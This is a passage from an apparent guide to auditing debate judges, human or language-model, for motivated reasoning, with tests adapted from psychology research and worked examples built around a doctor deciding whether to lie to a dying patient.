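An auditor can treat transitivity as a presumption, like the exclusions on a relevance list. A judge who thinks different considerations govern different comparisons can say so in advance, and the auditor can check whether she applies the same pattern to other cases with the same structure. If she does, the auditor shouldn't record the circle as an error. The developer still can't use those three verdicts to train a system to choose the best option, because according to the judge no option is best.

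## Checking whether moral conclusions distort a judge's view of the facts

A judge's verdicts can be fully consistent with each other and still rest on a distorted view of the facts. Suppose Ines hears a powerful speech about betrayal and concludes that lying to a dying patient is wrong in itself. The speech contained nothing about whether patients believe such lies. Yet she now thinks that this patient would probably see through the lie, and that the truth would upset him less than she had supposed. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call this process "factualization", in which people build factual-sounding justifications for moral evaluations they already hold.

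An auditor can call this an error without deciding whether the doctor may lie, because people on both sides can agree that the speech gave Ines no evidence about the patient. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) cites the philosopher Elliott Sober for the general point that whether it would be morally good to believe something provides no new information about whether it is true. Sober allows that moral and factual claims can bear on each other when background knowledge connects them. For example, if Ines learned that an ethics board had condemned such lies after reviewing fifty cases, she would have some reason to think that the lies had turned out badly.

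The error also makes one value count twice. In the earlier model without a party bonus, the judge rules for mercy when qm − h > 0, where q is the chance that the patient will believe the lie. Suppose a judge has m = 8, h = 6 and q = 0.8, for a total of +0.4. The speech persuades her to raise h to 6.2, which is a legitimate change of values. Her total falls to +0.2, so she still rules that the doctor may lie. But if the speech also lowers her estimate of q to 0.7, the total becomes 5.6 − 6.2 = −0.6, and she rules against the lie. Debaters trained on such verdicts would learn that a good moral speech can win factual disputes too.

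### Moral essays that changed factual beliefs

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often resolve moral conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their moral view of the act itself. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, they surveyed 1,567 visitors to a psychology website for one study, asking about capital punishment, forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and promoting condoms in sex education. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how wrong each practice was and whether it would be wrong even if it achieved its aims. They then estimated its drawbacks and benefits.

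On all four issues, the more strongly people condemned a practice regardless of its results, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it. People who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease also tended to think that condoms were less effective at preventing both. Someone could believe that the death penalty deters murder and is still wrong, but few participants held mixed views like this.

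The survey alone doesn't show whether the moral or the factual belief came first. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* acknowledges that participants might be consequentialists who condemn the death penalty because they think it does little good. Asking whether the practice is wrong "even if" it works reduces this problem, but people may fail to set aside their factual beliefs when they answer.

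Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after giving them an essay arguing that it is either inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other benefit or drawback. The essays changed people's moral views in the intended direction, and their factual beliefs shifted to match. People who read the essay against capital punishment came to think the practice less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people, while those who read the essay in favour shifted the opposite way.

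An essay with no facts can still remind judges of facts they know. A judge who reads that the state must never kill might remember a wrongful execution, and would then be using real evidence. But if the essay determines which evidence comes to mind, this selective memory is also a distortion. An auditor can limit it by giving all judges the same summary of the evidence beforehand.

Choosing well-informed judges may not help. Pacific Standard reports that the link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger among people who had firm moral convictions and considered themselves knowledgeable. It was also stronger among conservatives, but Dan Kahan points out in a commentary for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that this difference was modest and that liberals showed the link too. He suspects that skilled reasoners are more vulnerable because they are better at interpreting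 messy evidence in ways that suit them.

Moral disapproval can also lower people's opinion of the evidence. Colombo and colleagues asked 101 people to assess six invented scientific reports, three of which supported morally offensive conclusions, such as that men succeed more because they have greater cognitive capacities. Participants rated how well conducted the reports were on a five-point scale, giving the offensive ones an average of 3.36 and the neutral ones 3.76. In a second experiment, paying people to be accurate did not reduce the effect, which suggests that they were doing more than expressing disapproval.

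However, the two sets of reports were not perfectly matched. In a pilot study, students had rated one of the neutral conclusions, that eating breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight, as far more credible than any of the others. Ordinary doubt about surprising claims may therefore explain some of the gap in the first experiment.

### One video, two protests

A moral conclusion can also affect what people report seeing. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed all participants the same video of a demonstration. Half believed the protesters were outside an abortion clinic, opposing abortion. The other half believed the protesters were outside a recruitment centre, opposing the military's ban on openly gay service members.

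According to Kahan's account for the Cultural Cognition Project, viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit that the protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the entrance, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. The researchers used footage of real demonstrations and checked with a group of judges and lawyers that either story was believable.

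Viewers answered questions about what had happened and about the law. A passage from the article, quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, gives the share of each cultural group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians.

| Viewers' outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | −35 points |
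| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | +31 points |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | −21 points |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | +21 points |

The difference of differences between the first two groups is 66 points. Disagreement about how much disruption a protest may cause can't explain this, because the viewers were reporting whether there was any blocking, and each group's answer depended on the cause. (They may have had different prior beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves, a possibility that the next section takes up.)

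Moral debates allow a simpler version of this test, because judges' answers can be checked against the transcript. After the verdict, the auditor can ask judges what the debaters said, for example whether the honesty debater conceded that the patient would be distressed. Half the questions should be ones where a mistake would favour the mercy side, and half ones where it would favour the honesty side. Suppose 60 judges each make one mistake, and 42 of the mistakes favour the side the judge chose. If mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The result wouldn't show whether the judges misremembered because of their verdicts or reached their verdicts because they had misread the transcript.

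### Running the test on a debate

The auditor can adapt Liu and Ditto's experiment to check the judge's view of facts outside the transcript. The auditor first lists the factual claims that each side relies on and asks both debaters to approve the wording. In the doctor debate, these might include that the patient will believe the lie, that other patients will find out within a year, and that the patient would make a will if he knew he was dying. Each claim should be one that an observer could in principle check, whatever the observer thinks about lying.

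The auditor then gives judges the factual evidence and asks them how probable each claim is. Each judge next reads one of three speeches, chosen at random, and estimates the probabilities again. One speech argues that deceiving a dying person is a betrayal, another argues that mercy is a doctor's highest duty, and the third, for comparison, is on an unrelated topic. People from both sides should check the speeches beforehand and remove anything that could count as evidence for a claim on the list.

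Suppose 100 judges read each speech and give these average estimates of the chance that the patient will believe the lie.

| Speech | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For honesty | 64% | 58% | −6 points |
| Unrelated | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| For mercy | 64% | 68% | +4 points |

The two moral speeches moved estimates 10 points apart. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of this gap is 20 × √(2/100), or 2.8 points. The 95% interval is about 10 ± 5.5 points, so the auditor can conclude that moral argument alone shifted factual estimates.

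Some questions on the list should be irrelevant to the verdict, such as whether the patient will have a visitor this week. If answers to these change as much as answers to the relevant questions, the speeches may have altered the judges' mood or the way they use the scale. Judges may also stick to their first estimates to look consistent, which would hide an effect. To check for this, the auditor can give some judges the questions only after the speech. With a language model judge, the auditor can avoid the problem by collecting the estimates from before and after the speech in separate conversations.

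Speeches won't reveal a distortion in judges whose moral views are too firm to move, since their first estimates may already be distorted. For these judges, the auditor can change the moral character of the act and keep the evidence the same. For example, a nurse who doesn't know the result of a treatment reads the patient a note from his doctor saying that it worked. The note is true in one version of the case and a lie in the other. The patient has the same symptoms in both versions and hears the same words in the same voice, so he should be equally likely to believe the note that evening. If judges who condemn lying think he is less likely to believe the false note, their moral view has probably affected the estimate.

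### The Denver bullet dispute

If a judge's values distort factual estimates, an institution can ask some people for the factual estimates and others for the value judgments. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a well-known precedent, a dispute about police ammunition. In 1974, the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed bullets because they too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries.

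Public hearings followed, and both sides brought in ballistics experts. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, they mixed up what a bullet should do with what each bullet does. Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought that policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and that the ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

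In 1976, Hammond and Adelman published their solution. They first learned from policymakers that three effects of a bullet mattered: its stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect, without having to say which bullet the police should use. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, weighting the three effects equally, and recommended the bullet that came out best. The police and the city council accepted it, and it went into use.

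The equal weights used to settle the moral disagreement did not determine whether the recommended bullet was better than the standard one. According to the experts' ratings, it stopped people more effectively, was less likely to cause serious injury and was less of a threat to bystanders. Anyone who cared only about these three effects would therefore have preferred it to the standard bullet, whatever weights they gave them. The weights could affect only how it compared with the other alternatives.

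Equal weights were less neutral than they sound for those comparisons. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded, which presumably means they rose and fell together. If so, giving each of the three factors a third of the weight put two thirds on avoiding harm and one third on stopping power. An auditor of the doctor debate could make the same mistake by listing "distress" and "loss of peace of mind" as separate effects, which would count much of the case for mercy twice.

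The outcome shows that separating facts from values can end a political dispute, but not that the experts' ratings were accurate. Denver was also lucky that one option improved on the existing bullet in every respect. The doctor has no option that is both kinder and more honest than the others, so the verdict will often depend on how the judges weigh kindness against honesty.

### Combining the two answers

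A fact panel can read the evidence without the moral speeches and estimate the chance that the patient will believe the lie. Separately, the judges can say how high that chance would have to be for them to let the doctor lie. This threshold is h/m in the earlier model, or (h − b)/m for a judge with a party bonus of b. The table uses the weights given to Ines, Lena and Tom at the start.

| Judge | Lowest chance at which the doctor may lie | Verdict if the panel estimates 65% | Verdict if the panel estimates 80% |
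|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | None is high enough | May not lie | May not lie |
| Lena | 71% | May not lie | May lie |
| Tom, without party labels | None is high enough | May not lie | May not lie |
| Tom, with his party's label on the mercy side | 60% | May lie | May lie |

Ines and Lena still disagree when the panel estimates 80%, and they should, because they weigh honesty and comfort differently. Neither can now adjust the facts to protect a preferred verdict. However, the procedure doesn't correct for Tom's loyalty to his party, because that loyalty changed his threshold instead of his estimate, so source swaps are still needed to detect it.

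Members of the fact panel have moral views too, and their expertise may not keep those views out of their estimates. For example, the judges Kahan and colleagues tested on matched legal cases were divided along cultural lines over climate change. The panel should therefore include people with different moral views, and the auditor should give some members the moral speeches to see whether their estimates change. If possible, members shouldn't know which answer helps which side. For the doctor debate, they could estimate how often patients in general believe reassuring news, without learning that the question concerns a lie.

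Thresholds are also an unfamiliar way to give a moral opinion, so an auditor should collect ordinary verdicts too and ask judges about any that their thresholds don't predict. A judge may have a good explanation. For example, she may think that if the patient doesn't believe the lie, the attempt itself will hurt him, a harm the simple formula leaves out.

### When people think morality should shape belief

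This method assumes that moral reasons have no place in factual estimates, but many people disagree. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, give the example of Elizabeth and Jane Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, sisters who know the same things about a new neighbour. Elizabeth withholds judgment, while Jane gives him the benefit of the doubt. In three studies of everyday situations like this, people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence alone didn't support. They required less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, and sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a justification in its own right.

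People also apply these standards to themselves. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) first asked samples of 122 and 225 adults about beliefs such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. Participants held some beliefs that they thought were morally good but poorly supported by evidence. In later experiments, people whose reasoning had a moral bias recognised its influence and still considered their reasoning ideal. Cohen's students, by contrast, denied that party labels had swayed them.

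An auditor can therefore learn something by asking judges whether a moral speech changed their estimate, and whether it should have. But telling judges about the bias may not lead them to correct it, because they may not regard it as a fault. Recruiting judges who say that only evidence should count is not enough either. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) found that even people who held this view were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive.

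People's approval of such reasoning doesn't make it right, but some philosophers defend versions of it. The traditional view, which W. K. Clifford put most strongly, is that nobody should ever believe anything on insufficient evidence. Defenders of moral encroachment reply that how much evidence is sufficient depends partly on the moral stakes. Suppose nearly everyone of one race at a party is a waiter, and a guest concludes that a man of that race is a waiter too. The statistics make this likely, but if the man is actually a guest, the mistake would insult him. On this view, the belief requires more evidence than a harmless belief that is equally probable.

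An auditor can accept this because it changes how much evidence a person needs without changing the probability, like the indirect role that Douglas gives to values. Suppose two judges would each let the doctor lie if the patient were more than 75% likely to believe it, and the evidence supports an estimate of 80%. One judge accepts that estimate but forbids the lie because she raises her threshold to 90%. The other misjudges the facts, forbidding the lie because she has persuaded herself that the chance is only 70%.

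The auditor can tell them apart by asking for the estimate and the threshold separately. The auditor should ask for the estimate as a probability, because the first judge might truthfully say that she doesn't "believe" the lie will work, meaning that 80% isn't certain enough for her. The auditor can also ask for the same probability with a different purpose in mind, such as deciding whether to have a counsellor ready. If a judge's estimate changes with the purpose, she is probably including her threshold in it. Cusimano and Lombrozo classify even a shift in the threshold as bias, so some of what their participants approved of would be legitimate in a judge.

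Other philosophers go further and think moral reasons can compete directly with evidence. Sarah Stroud argues that good friends owe each other a more favourable reading of the facts than a neutral observer would give. If she is right, Jane may owe her neighbour a kind opinion, but a judge is not a friend of the doctor or the patient. Developers and other judges will also rely on the judge's estimate, and they may not share the moral view that changed it.

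A judge may still object to using some evidence. Suppose patients from one ethnic group are, on average, more likely to believe reassurance from doctors. A judge might think it disrespectful to use this patient's ethnicity to predict what he will believe. The relevance list can then exclude that statistic for everybody, and the fact panel can estimate the chance from the remaining evidence. The estimate may be less accurate, but the institution will have accepted that openly, and the exclusion will apply whichever side the statistic would have helped.

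### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The method works only if the factual questions are purely factual, but many words in moral debates both describe an act and evaluate it. Philosophers call these thick concepts. "Cruel" describes an act as causing suffering and also condemns it. "Coercion" can mean any serious threat, or only a threat that nobody has a right to make.

Some of the questions in the protest experiment have this problem. A commenter on Hacker News recalls protesters who occupied the main route through a university campus, leaving a slightly longer way round. Everyone agreed about what had happened, but whether they called the route "blocked" depended on which side they supported. Some of the experiment's 66-point difference could therefore come from different uses of the word "blocking". That would still be a double standard if viewers changed the meaning to suit the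 cause, but it would not show that they saw different events. Viewers' answers also varied with the cause when they were asked whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces, a question that leaves less room for interpretation.

The usual remedy is to replace the thick word with something observable. An auditor can ask how many pedestrians turned back and how close the protesters stood to them, rather than whether the protesters blocked the entrance. In the doctor debate, "the lie will harm the patient" could become "the patient will discover the lie before he dies" and "he will spend his last days in greater distress".

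But rewording can remove part of the disagreement. The honesty debater may believe that deception harms the patient even if he never discovers it and dies content, because it takes away his chance to face his death knowingly. The mercy debater may reply that nothing can harm him unless it makes his life feel worse. They could agree on every observable detail and still disagree about whether the lie harms him. If a moral speech persuades a judge that it does, she may have changed her idea of harm without making a factual mistake. The judges who decide on values should handle such questions, and a fact panel shouldn't assign them a probability.

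Judgments about intention and causation are harder to classify. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe an experiment in which people read about a young man who had a traffic accident while speeding home. They considered him more of a cause of the accident if he was rushing to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide an anniversary present for them. People also tend to call a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one, even when the person responsible acted the same way in both cases. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto interpret such results as moral views distorting beliefs about what happened. Some philosophers think instead that moral judgment is part of what people ordinarily mean by "intentional" or "cause", in which case these answers are not mistaken.

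An auditor can avoid part of this dispute by asking what the doctor knew, what he wanted and what would have happened if he had stayed silent. The answers may not settle whether he "intended" the family's later grief. If the verdict depends on that word, the auditor can report that judges applied it differently, but can't count the difference as a mistake about the facts.

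## Showing that an error is motivated

Suppose Tom puts the chance that the patient will believe the lie at 85%, when the transcript supports about 65%. The error helps the mercy side, which has his party's label. It would be a motivated bias if he made it because he wanted his party to be right, but it could also have an unmotivated cause. He may have believed for years, on ordinary evidence, that patients take doctors at their word, or he may have skimmed the transcript and missed a passage about how suspicious this patient is.

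### What each explanation predicts

A single estimate isn't enough to tell whether a judge's error came from a wish, a sincere belief the judge held before seeing the evidence, or carelessness. Over many debates, however, the three causes should produce different errors.

| Explanation | Direction of the errors | Effect of a larger reward for accuracy | Effect of closer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
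| Wish for a conclusion | Towards the wanted conclusion, changing sides if the wish does | Errors shrink, unless the wish matters more to the judge than the reward | Little change, or better excuses |
| Sincere prior belief | Towards what the judge already believed, welcome or not | Little change, because the judge is already giving her best estimate | Errors shrink if the transcript contains evidence against the belief |
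| Carelessness | No steady direction, or one that depends on something like speaking order | Errors shrink | Errors shrink |

*Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking* proposes using rewards for accuracy to tell a wish from a sincere belief. People who ignore advice from the other party's supporters may honestly think those supporters are less competent. Ignoring the advice is then their best attempt at accuracy, so raising the reward should not change their behavior. If they simply dislike agreeing with the other party, a higher reward gives them more reason to set that dislike aside, so they should ignore the advice less.

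Raising the reward for accuracy would not show conclusively whether a judge's errors are motivated. Errors that survive a higher reward could come from a sincere belief, or from a wish too strong for the reward to overcome. Errors that shrink could come from carelessness, because people who stand to earn more also read more closely. The auditor can check for carelessness by adding questions on which the judge has no preference, since careless errors should shrink there too. Moral debates have no answer key, so the auditor can pay a judge only for accuracy about the facts, not for a correct verdict.

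Some findings from earlier sections count against carelessness as the explanation. Rewards for accuracy did not stop Colombo and colleagues' participants from marking down research with offensive conclusions, and Tappin and McKay found that effortful thinking alone did not weaken the influence of party labels. Both results could still be explained by a wish or a sincere belief, which are much harder to tell apart.

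### Why opposing evidence can look worse to a fair judge

The classic evidence for motivated reasoning comes from an experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so the quality of the methods could not explain a preference for one result.

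Students on both sides thought the study that supported their own view was more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, they also reported that their views had become stronger. (Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students how much they had changed, which is less reliable than comparing their opinions before and after.)

It can be rational to rate evidence against your view as weaker than evidence for it. If a bathroom scale showed that you had lost half your weight overnight, you would doubt the scale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, likewise implies that you should trust a study less if its result is very unlikely given what you already believe.

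Suppose a new study finds that most dying patients believe false reassurance. Before the study, Lena thought this 80% likely and Ines thought it 20% likely. Both think a study like this has a 60% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer, and an unsound one is equally likely to get either answer.

For Lena, the chance that the study is sound and has this result is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance that it is unsound and has this result is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Having seen the result, she should put the chance that the study is sound at 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or 71%. For Ines, the chance that the study is sound and has this result is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so she should put the chance that it is sound at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.20), or 38%. They now disagree sharply about how good this study is, though they had the same opinion of such studies beforehand and neither wanted a particular result.

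The evidence still moves both judges in the same direction. Lena's belief that most patients are fooled rises from 80% to 94%, and Ines's rises from 20% to 50%. Fair judges can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something besides their starting beliefs, such as whom to trust.

Suppose two judges both put the chance that the patient will believe the lie at 50%, and both would allow the lie if that chance were above 71%. They read a study by ward staff, which finds that patients believe reassurance, and one by a patients' group, which finds that they don't. One judge thinks ward staff get such questions right 80% of the time and patients' groups 60%. Her odds become (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) = 2.67, or 73%, so she allows the lie. The other judge reverses the two reliability figures, ends at 27%, and forbids it. They reach opposite verdicts without any bias, even though they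 have the same values, starting belief and evidence.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies this objection to two common designs. In an outcome-switching experiment, such as Lord, Ross and Lepper's, people rate studies that have the same methods but a welcome or an unwelcome result. In a party-cue experiment, such as Cohen's study of welfare policies, people rate the same policy backed by different parties. Because assignment is random, a researcher can conclude that the switch caused the difference in ratings. To conclude that a motive caused it, the researcher also has to assume that the switch affected ratings only through people's motives. That assumption is often false, because switching the result also changes how well the study fits what a reader already believed, and switching the party changes what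 a reader can infer about the policy.

The same objection applies to the protest video in the previous section. A viewer who sincerely thinks that protesters against the military often obstruct people has more reason to think an unclear shot of a crowd by a door shows obstruction when the crowd is protesting against the military. The 66-point difference is therefore weaker evidence that viewers saw what they wanted to see than it first appears. The objection also applies to source swaps, which can show that a party label changed Tom's verdict but not why.

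Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves a stronger result. In a natural model of a person who wants both to be accurate and to reach a certain conclusion, there is always an unbiased person with a different prior who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose Tom starts at even odds that the patient will believe the lie, but wanting to conclude this doubles his odds. Evidence that favours belief by 3 to 1 takes him to 6 to 1, or 86%. Evidence against it by the same margin takes him to 2 to 3, or 40%. An unbiased judge who started at 2 to 1 because of her experience on a ward would reach the same two figures, so more debates about the same question would not distinguish her from Tom.

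Kunda (1990) recounts that some theorists had already given up on resolving whether errors are motivated, at least in studies of how people explain events, because anyone could explain any result either with or without motives. Recent work has made the strongest claims about motives less plausible. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research as a whole does not show partisan motivated reasoning to be pervasive or inevitable. In *The Fairest Test*, a researcher recalls expecting sceptics to resist corrections to COVID-19 misinformation, but finding that their beliefs often moved towards the evidence.

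### Messages with nothing to learn from

One way around the problem is to give people information that should not change an unbiased person's mind, whatever they already believe. Thaler did this with about 1,000 Americans in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower.

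The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants were not told which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News. A participant who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess should expect True News to send "higher" half the time. She should expect the same of Fake News, because it sends "higher" whenever the answer is lower. She therefore can't learn anything about the source from either message.

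Thaler's model adds a term for the wish to Bayes' rule:

logit P(true source | message) = logit p + log[P(message | true source)/P(message | false source)] + φΔm

Here p is the chance of a true source before the message arrives, Δm is how much the person would prefer the message to be true, and φ is how far such preferences sway them. The design makes both probabilities in the middle term ½, so the term is zero for everyone. An unbiased reader has φ = 0 and gives the same answer after either message. A reader who reacts too little to evidence or clings to prior beliefs also gives the same answer after either message, since neither habit depends on whether the message is "higher" or "lower".

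Participants rated a message 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News when it suited their political party (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants therefore seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

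Thaler checked several other explanations. Participants might have enjoyed endorsing their party without believing the message, but when half of them could revise their guesses, they were more likely to follow messages that suited their party. Accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus, so the distortion persisted despite a modest reward for accuracy. The most plausible remaining explanation is that people's first guesses understated their real views, which they worked out only on the second screen. Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about welcome messages (14.6 seconds) than unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), but the similar times do not rule out this explanation.

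The distortion was real but small. The average rating was 57%, so people rated welcome messages at roughly 62% and unwelcome ones at 53%. A welcome message raised the perceived odds that the source was truthful by a factor of about 1.2, and an unwelcome one lowered them by about the same factor. A factor of 1.2 would move Tom's estimate from 65% to 69%, well short of 85%. If it applied to each of six points in a debate, it would move his estimate to 85%. Thaler gave people only one message per question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect builds up.

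Another result makes wishes harder to separate from priors. On political topics, participants trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones. A false message always pushed them further in the direction of their existing error, and they seem to have preferred that direction. This suggests that some of their original errors came from earlier wishes, so a prior belief that is now sincere can still have started as a motivated one.

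### Running the test on the doctor debate

An auditor can adapt Thaler's design to find out whether party loyalty distorts how judges treat facts.

1. The auditor chooses several factual questions that bear on the debate and have known numerical answers. One might be what percentage of patients in a hospital's survey wanted to know if a treatment had failed. A high figure helps the honesty side. The auditor adds some questions that help neither side, such as how many beds the hospital has.
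2. The auditor tells each judge which party backs which side, assigning the labels at random. This has to happen before the judge guesses. If she thinks her party's position is a clue to the answer, she will then have used the clue already.
3. For each question, the judge gives the number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She earns more for a closer guess.
4. A coin toss selects a truthful or a false source, and the judge reads that the answer is higher or lower than her guess.
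5. The judge estimates the chance that the source was truthful, again with a reward for accuracy.
6. The auditor compares her ratings of messages that help her party's side with her ratings of messages that hurt it, and shows her the correct answers at the end.

Suppose 200 judges take part. On average, they put the chance that a message came from a truthful source at 61% for helpful messages, 52% for harmful ones and 56% for those about irrelevant questions. The gap between helpful and harmful messages is 9 points. If that gap has a standard deviation of 30 points across judges, its standard error is 30/√200, or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval is about 9 ± 4 points. Long-held beliefs about patients can't explain the gap, because the labels were random and the judges' guesses already reflected those beliefs.

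The test covers only questions of fact. If loyalty makes Tom care less about honesty, no source can truthfully tell him that his weight on honesty is too low. Tom will also pass the test if his wish had its full effect on his first guess, because the message is uninformative relative to that guess, however distorted the guess is.

### Mistakes that appear only when they help

Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Motivated Errors*, compare how often people make the same mistake when it is convenient and when it is not. A 2022 version reports three sets of experiments with 5,432 people. Participants made addition errors when these could help them justify a selfish choice, but not when Exley and Kessler removed the selfish motive, so they were evidently able to add.

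The experiments also covered anchoring and correlation neglect (treating several pieces of information as independent when they share a source). Selfish motives sometimes made these errors more common and sometimes less common, which means that people can also avoid an ordinary mistake when it would go against their interests. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister regenerated all the published results from the original data and code, but they could not fully check how robust the results are because some participant-level data were missing.

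Correlation neglect is easy to build into a debate. Suppose a debater cites three reports that all rely on the same survey of one ward. A judge who treats them as three separate findings has made a mistake, whatever she thinks about lying. The auditor writes three versions of the debate. The repeated survey helps the mercy side in the first, helps the honesty side in the second, and concerns something irrelevant in the third. A hundred judges who favour mercy read each version.

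| What the repeated survey supports | Judges who count it three times |
|---|---|
| The mercy side | 34% |
| Neither side | 24% |
| The honesty side | 16% |

Carelessness alone would produce about 24% in every row. The first and last rows differ by 18 points, with a 95% interval of about ±12, so these judges are probably checking unwelcome reports more carefully than welcome ones.

Prior beliefs could still be responsible for the mistakes. A judge who expects patients to believe reassurance won't be surprised by three reports that they do, and may see no reason to check where the reports came from. Exley and Kessler largely avoid this problem because their participants' motive was money, and standing to gain from a wrong sum is not evidence about what the sum is. An auditor can do something similar in trial debates that nobody will use for training or oversight. A coin toss decides which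 ruling, mercy or honesty, results in a donation to a charity the judge chose. If her mistakes favor whichever side brings the donation, her wish for the donation caused them, because a coin toss can't change what she already believed about patients. This would show that a stake can bias her judgment, but not that her party loyalty does.

### Changing when the judge learns what to want

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) use real political information and change only its order. An unbiased person should end up with the same belief whatever the order. But if people first learn which side to root for, what they want to be true can influence how they read everything that follows.

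In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants evaluated American ballot proposals. Some learned which party's members supported a proposal before reading reasons for and against it, and others learned this afterwards. An endorsement from their own party changed participants' voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, but it had no more influence when they saw it before the reasons than when they saw it after. Little and Nunnari conclude that people may simply have used the endorsement as information, trusting their party to support good policies.

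In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, people who had to defend the proposal were about 7% likelier to plan a yes vote than people who had to attack it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The study used no party labels, so the need to argue a side was enough to affect how participants used the information.

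This is moderately good news for debate, since judges evaluate arguments and leave the advocacy to the debaters. It also suggests caution about asking judges to defend a provisional verdict before they have read everything.

An auditor can run the order test on verdicts without knowing any correct answers. The auditor randomly assigns party labels to the sides of the doctor debate, then shows them to some judges before the speeches and to others after. Suppose the label of a judge's own party moves verdicts by 10 percentage points when it comes last and 22 when it comes first. The extra 12 points suggest that the label changed how judges read the speeches. With 400 judges for each combination of label and order, or 1,600 in total, the 95% interval is about 12 ± 10 points. Few institutions could recruit that many people, but testing a language model this way would be easy.

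The test would miss Tom under the earlier model, because his party bonus is the same no matter when he sees the label. So the lack of an order effect in Little and Nunnari's first study doesn't show that the participants had no party loyalty.

Hypothetical questions may catch some of what the order test misses. Little and Nunnari describe work by Lilley and Wheaton, who found that people changed their beliefs less when information was real than when the same information was hypothetical, particularly when it was unfavourable. An auditor could ask Tom how he would rule if the patient had only a 50% chance of believing the lie, and later give him a debate in which both sides agree on that figure. If he would forbid the lie in the hypothetical but allows it in the debate, a prior belief about patients can't explain the change, because the figure is the same both times. He may still have found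 a new reason in the speeches, so judges with no stake should answer the same two questions for comparison.

### Prior beliefs in debates with an answer key

Two experiments on factual debates have measured how prior beliefs affect judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions two AI debaters argued opposite sides, and in others a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

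| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points, but the adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. So a correct general outlook gave little protection against a persuasive argument about a particular claim. The advantage of debate over the adviser was clear for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptics it could have been due to chance.

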